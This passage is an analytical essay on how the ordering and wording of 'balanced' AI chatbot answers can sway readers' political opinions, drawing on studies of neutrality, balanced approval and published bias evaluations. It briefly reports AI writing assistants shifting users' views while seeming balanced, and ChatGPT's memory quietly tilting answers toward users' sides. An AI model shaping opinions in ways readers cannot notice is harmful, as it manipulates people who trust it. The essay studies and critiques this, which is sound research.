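Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, describe how critics have replied to this argument. Hausman and Welch, for example, accept that surroundings always affect choices. But trying to influence people is avoidable, and they still see a moral difference between a layout designed to steer people and one that was not.

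Ivanković and Moles defend a narrower version of Thaler and Sunstein's argument. Suppose Carolyn loses her job, and her replacements, who do not know that layout affects what customers choose, happen to lay out the food almost exactly as she did. A new manager, James, understands these effects as well as Carolyn did and leaves the layout alone. Customers have the same grounds for complaint against James as against Carolyn, because both knew what each layout would do and chose this one. The argument implies only that already being in place does not count in a layout's favor, and it leaves open which layout is best.

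Unlike James, AI companies cannot yet predict which side gains from the order their models use. They can easily count how often their models open with each side, but nobody seems to have measured *D* for a balanced chatbot answer. An experiment on about 1,500 people would be a cheap way to find out, so ignorance is a weak excuse. Once a company knows the effect, keeping its model's usual order is as much a decision as changing it.

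Some unavoidable influences are also worse than others. A *D* of 8 points is worse than a *D* of 1, and a fixed order shifts public opinion more than a random one. It is harder to say how much intent matters. Ivanković and Moles think it matters little whether a manager intends an effect or only foresees it. But a company that picks an order because it helps a favoured policy also has a reason to slant the headings and examples, so its intent is at least a warning that they may be slanted.

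Some influences are also easier to correct for than others. Thaler and Sunstein's definition requires a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid. A child in a cafeteria who wants fries can walk past the carrots, but a reader swayed by the order of two paragraphs usually doesn't know it, so has no reason to resist. The order of a text therefore fits their definition less well than the order of food in a cafeteria.

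### When wording is a clue

Another defence of framing and order effects is that some are reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman held that a rational person's decision should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions they receive. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, object that this ignores how speakers choose their words. Drawing on their 2006 paper, they argue that people tend to mention whatever stands out to them. A speaker is more likely to describe a research team by its success rate if the team is generally impressive than if it is generally incompetent, even when the two teams' rates are the same. A listener can therefore learn something about the team from the word "success" as well as from the number.

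Suppose, as an invented example, that speakers quote the success rate for 80% of good teams and 40% of poor ones, and otherwise quote the failure rate. A listener who starts out 50% confident that a team is good should be 67% confident after hearing its success rate and 25% confident after hearing its failure rate. The two rates are logically equivalent, but listeners can end up 42 percentage points apart without making a mistake, because the speaker's choice of rate is evidence about the team.

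Sher and McKenzie make this claim only for descriptions of a single attribute, such as calling beef "75% lean" or "25% fat". They leave open how flexibly listeners use such clues and whether the claim extends to choices between risks, such as the disease problem.

The same reasoning can apply to order. Igou and Bless found that readers gave more weight to arguments placed where they expected the important ones, which makes sense if the writer put them there because they were important. An AI model, however, may simply open with the side that supports the proposal in the question. Readers who take that order as a ranking of the arguments are mistaken, although the same inference might be correct for a human columnist.

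If readers infer that the first case is the stronger one, a developer could make that inference correct by training the model to open with the stronger case. But the order would then be a verdict, which a balanced answer is supposed to leave to the reader. The alternative is to choose the order at random and tell readers so. Either approach is easier to defend than an unexplained order that looks like a ranking but isn't one.

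### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that developers should aim to approximate neutrality. Even a commitment to neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance, and a moderate position is still a position. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Fisher and colleagues add that a model could be neutral on average and still be biased in particular answers, as happens when a coin toss decides which side comes first.

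Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations of neutrality. In a single answer, a model can refuse, offer related facts without answering, present every reasonable viewpoint, or label its own bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's leaning, or come with a public account of its biases. People can also choose among systems that lean in different directions. Fisher and colleagues rate the eight on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Treating all users alike comes closest, failing only on user control.

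Balanced answers follow the approach of presenting every reasonable viewpoint, which Fisher and colleagues define mathematically as a *set* of viewpoints. Because a set has no order, two answers that arrange the same viewpoints differently can satisfy the definition equally well and still influence readers differently. Choosing a different system would not solve this problem at present, since all eight models in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study opened more often with the libertarian side.

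### Approval from both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for choosing among the many ways to present the same viewpoints. It defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from people on each side while keeping the two sides' approval equal.

Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer. The answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The point of *maximum equal approval* is the answer on this frontier with the smallest gap between *s*₁ and *s*₂. Without the frontier condition, a refusal that each side rates at 0.2 would qualify even if both sides would rate another answer higher.

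Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 American disputes about values, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took ten questions on each issue, nearly all from Reddit posts, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly slanted. Each question got eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer had an introduction, a paragraph of the same length for each side, and a closing comment on the trade-offs. On each issue, the supporters' paragraph came first for half of the questions, chosen at random.

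The 7,434 participants each judged one answer on each of four issues. They first stated their own position on the issue. They then read the answer without knowing which model had produced it, and rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of issues on which each kind of answer was the point of maximum equal approval.

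| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best on (of 20 issues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

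The balanced answer was best on 60% of the issues, and each side approved of it only about 0.06 less than of an answer that took its own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Stray and colleagues attribute this to people objecting that the answer included the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

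The near-equal averages are reliable, but the count of 12 issues is less so. Each kind of answer got only about 186 ratings per issue. If half came from each side and the standard deviation was 0.3, the gap between the sides on one issue would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09, wide enough that some of the winners could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show that GPT is better at balance than the other models, because nobody asked the other models for balanced answers.

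### Why equal approval is not equal influence

Participants stated their position only before reading, so the study cannot show whether any answer changed their minds. People can approve of a text that sways them. For example, most people who got suggestions from the slanted AI writing assistants called them balanced, but their opinions shifted anyway.

The readers who approve of an answer may also not be the ones it sways. Suppose that 45 of 100 readers firmly support compulsory voting, 45 firmly oppose it, and 10 are undecided. Supporters and opponents approve of a balanced answer equally in either order, while the undecided readers adopt whichever side comes first. Support is then 55% when the case for compulsory voting comes first and 45% when it comes second, so *D* is 10 points despite the equal approval.

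Putting each side first in half the answers can hide an effect of order on approval. If people on each side rate the answer 0.72 when their own case comes first and 0.66 when it comes last, both sides average 0.69. Stray and colleagues sensibly split the order this way to keep it from distorting their results. They have released their data, including roughly 3,700 people's ratings of balanced answers, so another researcher could check whether people approve more when their own side comes first.

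One argument against aiming for equal influence is that an AI system that persuaded nobody would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's minds, and that better arguments *should* persuade. This is a good reason not to demand that both sides gain equally from an answer. It does not justify influence that comes from the order of the arguments, since swapping two paragraphs improves neither argument.

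Stray and colleagues hope that partisans will act as a check by disapproving of weak arguments for their own side and misleading ones for the other. This could work well for misrepresentation and loaded words, which partisans are quick to notice. It is unlikely to work for order, because each person sees only one version and has nothing to compare it with. A future study could ask a random half of the participants for their position only after they have read the answer. Comparing the two orders within that half would give *D* directly.

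### Standards for order and wording

A developer who accepts that some influence will remain still needs rules for writing the answer. The simplest to apply is a swap test, in which the developer exchanges the two sides' paragraphs and checks whether the answer still reads as equally fair. The test is good for catching a last paragraph that rebuts the first, or a definition that appears in only one side's case. It also works on topics that don't split people into left and right.

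An answer can pass a swap test, seeming fair in both orders, and still sway readers toward whichever side comes first. People can also judge an answer for their own side to be about as fair as a balanced one. In Stray and colleagues' study, agreement that an answer was fair dropped by at most 2% on average when people read a balanced answer instead of one for their own side. A swap test should therefore use judges from both sides, and it cannot replace measuring readers' opinions.

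Another rule is to begin with whatever is most relevant to the question. If someone asks why people oppose compulsory voting, the opponents' reasons should come first, and a coin toss that put the supporters first would make the answer worse. The rule doesn't settle the order for "Should voting be compulsory?", where both cases are equally relevant. It also makes the order depend on who is asking, which can reintroduce a slant that a coin toss would remove. One of Stray and colleagues' questions, "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?", sounds like an opponent's, but under this rule the supporters' case should come first.

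A developer can require an AI to use terms that each side accepts. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support, which it calls passing the Ideological Turing Test. This works well for the paragraphs that present each side, where the AI can write "assisted dying" in the supporters' paragraph and "assisted suicide" in the opponents'. It is harder to apply to a shared heading, because either side could veto an accurate name that it dislikes.

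One way to address this is to give each side its own phrase, as Stray and colleagues do when they ask whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights". But the phrases are not opposites, and a person might want some of both.

Disclosure tells readers how a text was produced without changing the text. For example, an AI could note that a coin toss decided which side came first, so that readers don't take the order as a ranking. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" to describe a whole system's leanings and their sources. Such a label could include the share of answers that open with each side and the terms the model uses for disputed policies. It would probably be more useful to journalists and regulators than to ordinary users. But knowing about a bias doesn't remove its effect, and Fisher and colleagues cite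 evidence that models can sway people who know the models are biased.

The last standard is to give users control, for example with a button that puts the other side first. This would make the order visible and easy to correct, as Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge requires. The default order would still matter for people who never press the button, and others might use it to see their own side first every time.

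User control also differs from a system's guess about what the user wants. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit with 160 ChatGPT users in five American states in the last days before the midterm elections. Each person asked the same questions in their own account, twice with the memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers' political slant. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's side, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

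That shift is small, and the results are preliminary. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and its sources and tone hardly changed. The researchers infer that the slant came from what the answers emphasized. Users had not asked for this emphasis and could hardly have noticed it, since each would normally see only the personalized answer.

These standards can be combined. A system could order the arguments by relevance when the question clearly asks for one side, choose the order at random when it doesn't, explain the choice in a short note and offer a button to reverse the order. Before release, the text could be put through the swap test and reviewed by a panel with members from both sides.

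### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

The two companies' published evaluations cover emphasis and wording better than order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view (including with scare quotes), amplifying the user's slant (including with escalating language), expressing political opinions as its own, covering legitimate perspectives unequally (including through selective emphasis), and refusing without good reason. None of these faults concerns which side comes first, and grading answers one at a time could not reveal a habit of putting one side first.

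OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 10% of political responses were biased. OpenAI cited the evaluation again the following year in *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, where it also commits to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control".

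Anthropic's test swaps the request instead of the sides within an answer. A model might be asked once to defend a Democratic healthcare policy and once to defend a Republican one, and a grader model compares the two responses. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The grader checks for similar depth, engagement and evidence, and its criteria for persuasiveness include emotional resonance and rhetorical devices, so the test should catch some differences in vividness. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published on a machine-run site, Anthropic reported 99% for three newer models in October 2026.

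The score depends partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude puts more weight than GPT-5 on whether the two responses are equally well presented. Anthropic says it also decided against very strict comparisons because models would rarely pass if words like "although" had to appear at the same point in both responses. This is reasonable for essays on opposite sides, but the test therefore doesn't measure the order of material within a response. A model could defend each party's policy equally well on request and still open every balanced answer with the same party.

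Stray and colleagues criticize the companies' evaluations for being proprietary and opaque, for considering only the American left and right, and for not asking human readers. The first criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which has published its questions and grading instructions. The lack of human readers is more serious, because comparing two texts with a grader model can't establish how either one affects a reader.

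A company could easily check whether its model tends to present one political side first. It could ask the model 100 neutral questions, half worded so that the left supports the proposal and half so that the right does, and count which side each answer presents first. If the model had no such tendency, the left would come first in about 40% to 60% of the answers in 95 of 100 such tests. The company could then repeat the questions using each side's preferred terms, to see whether the model adopts those terms in the wording it uses for both sides.
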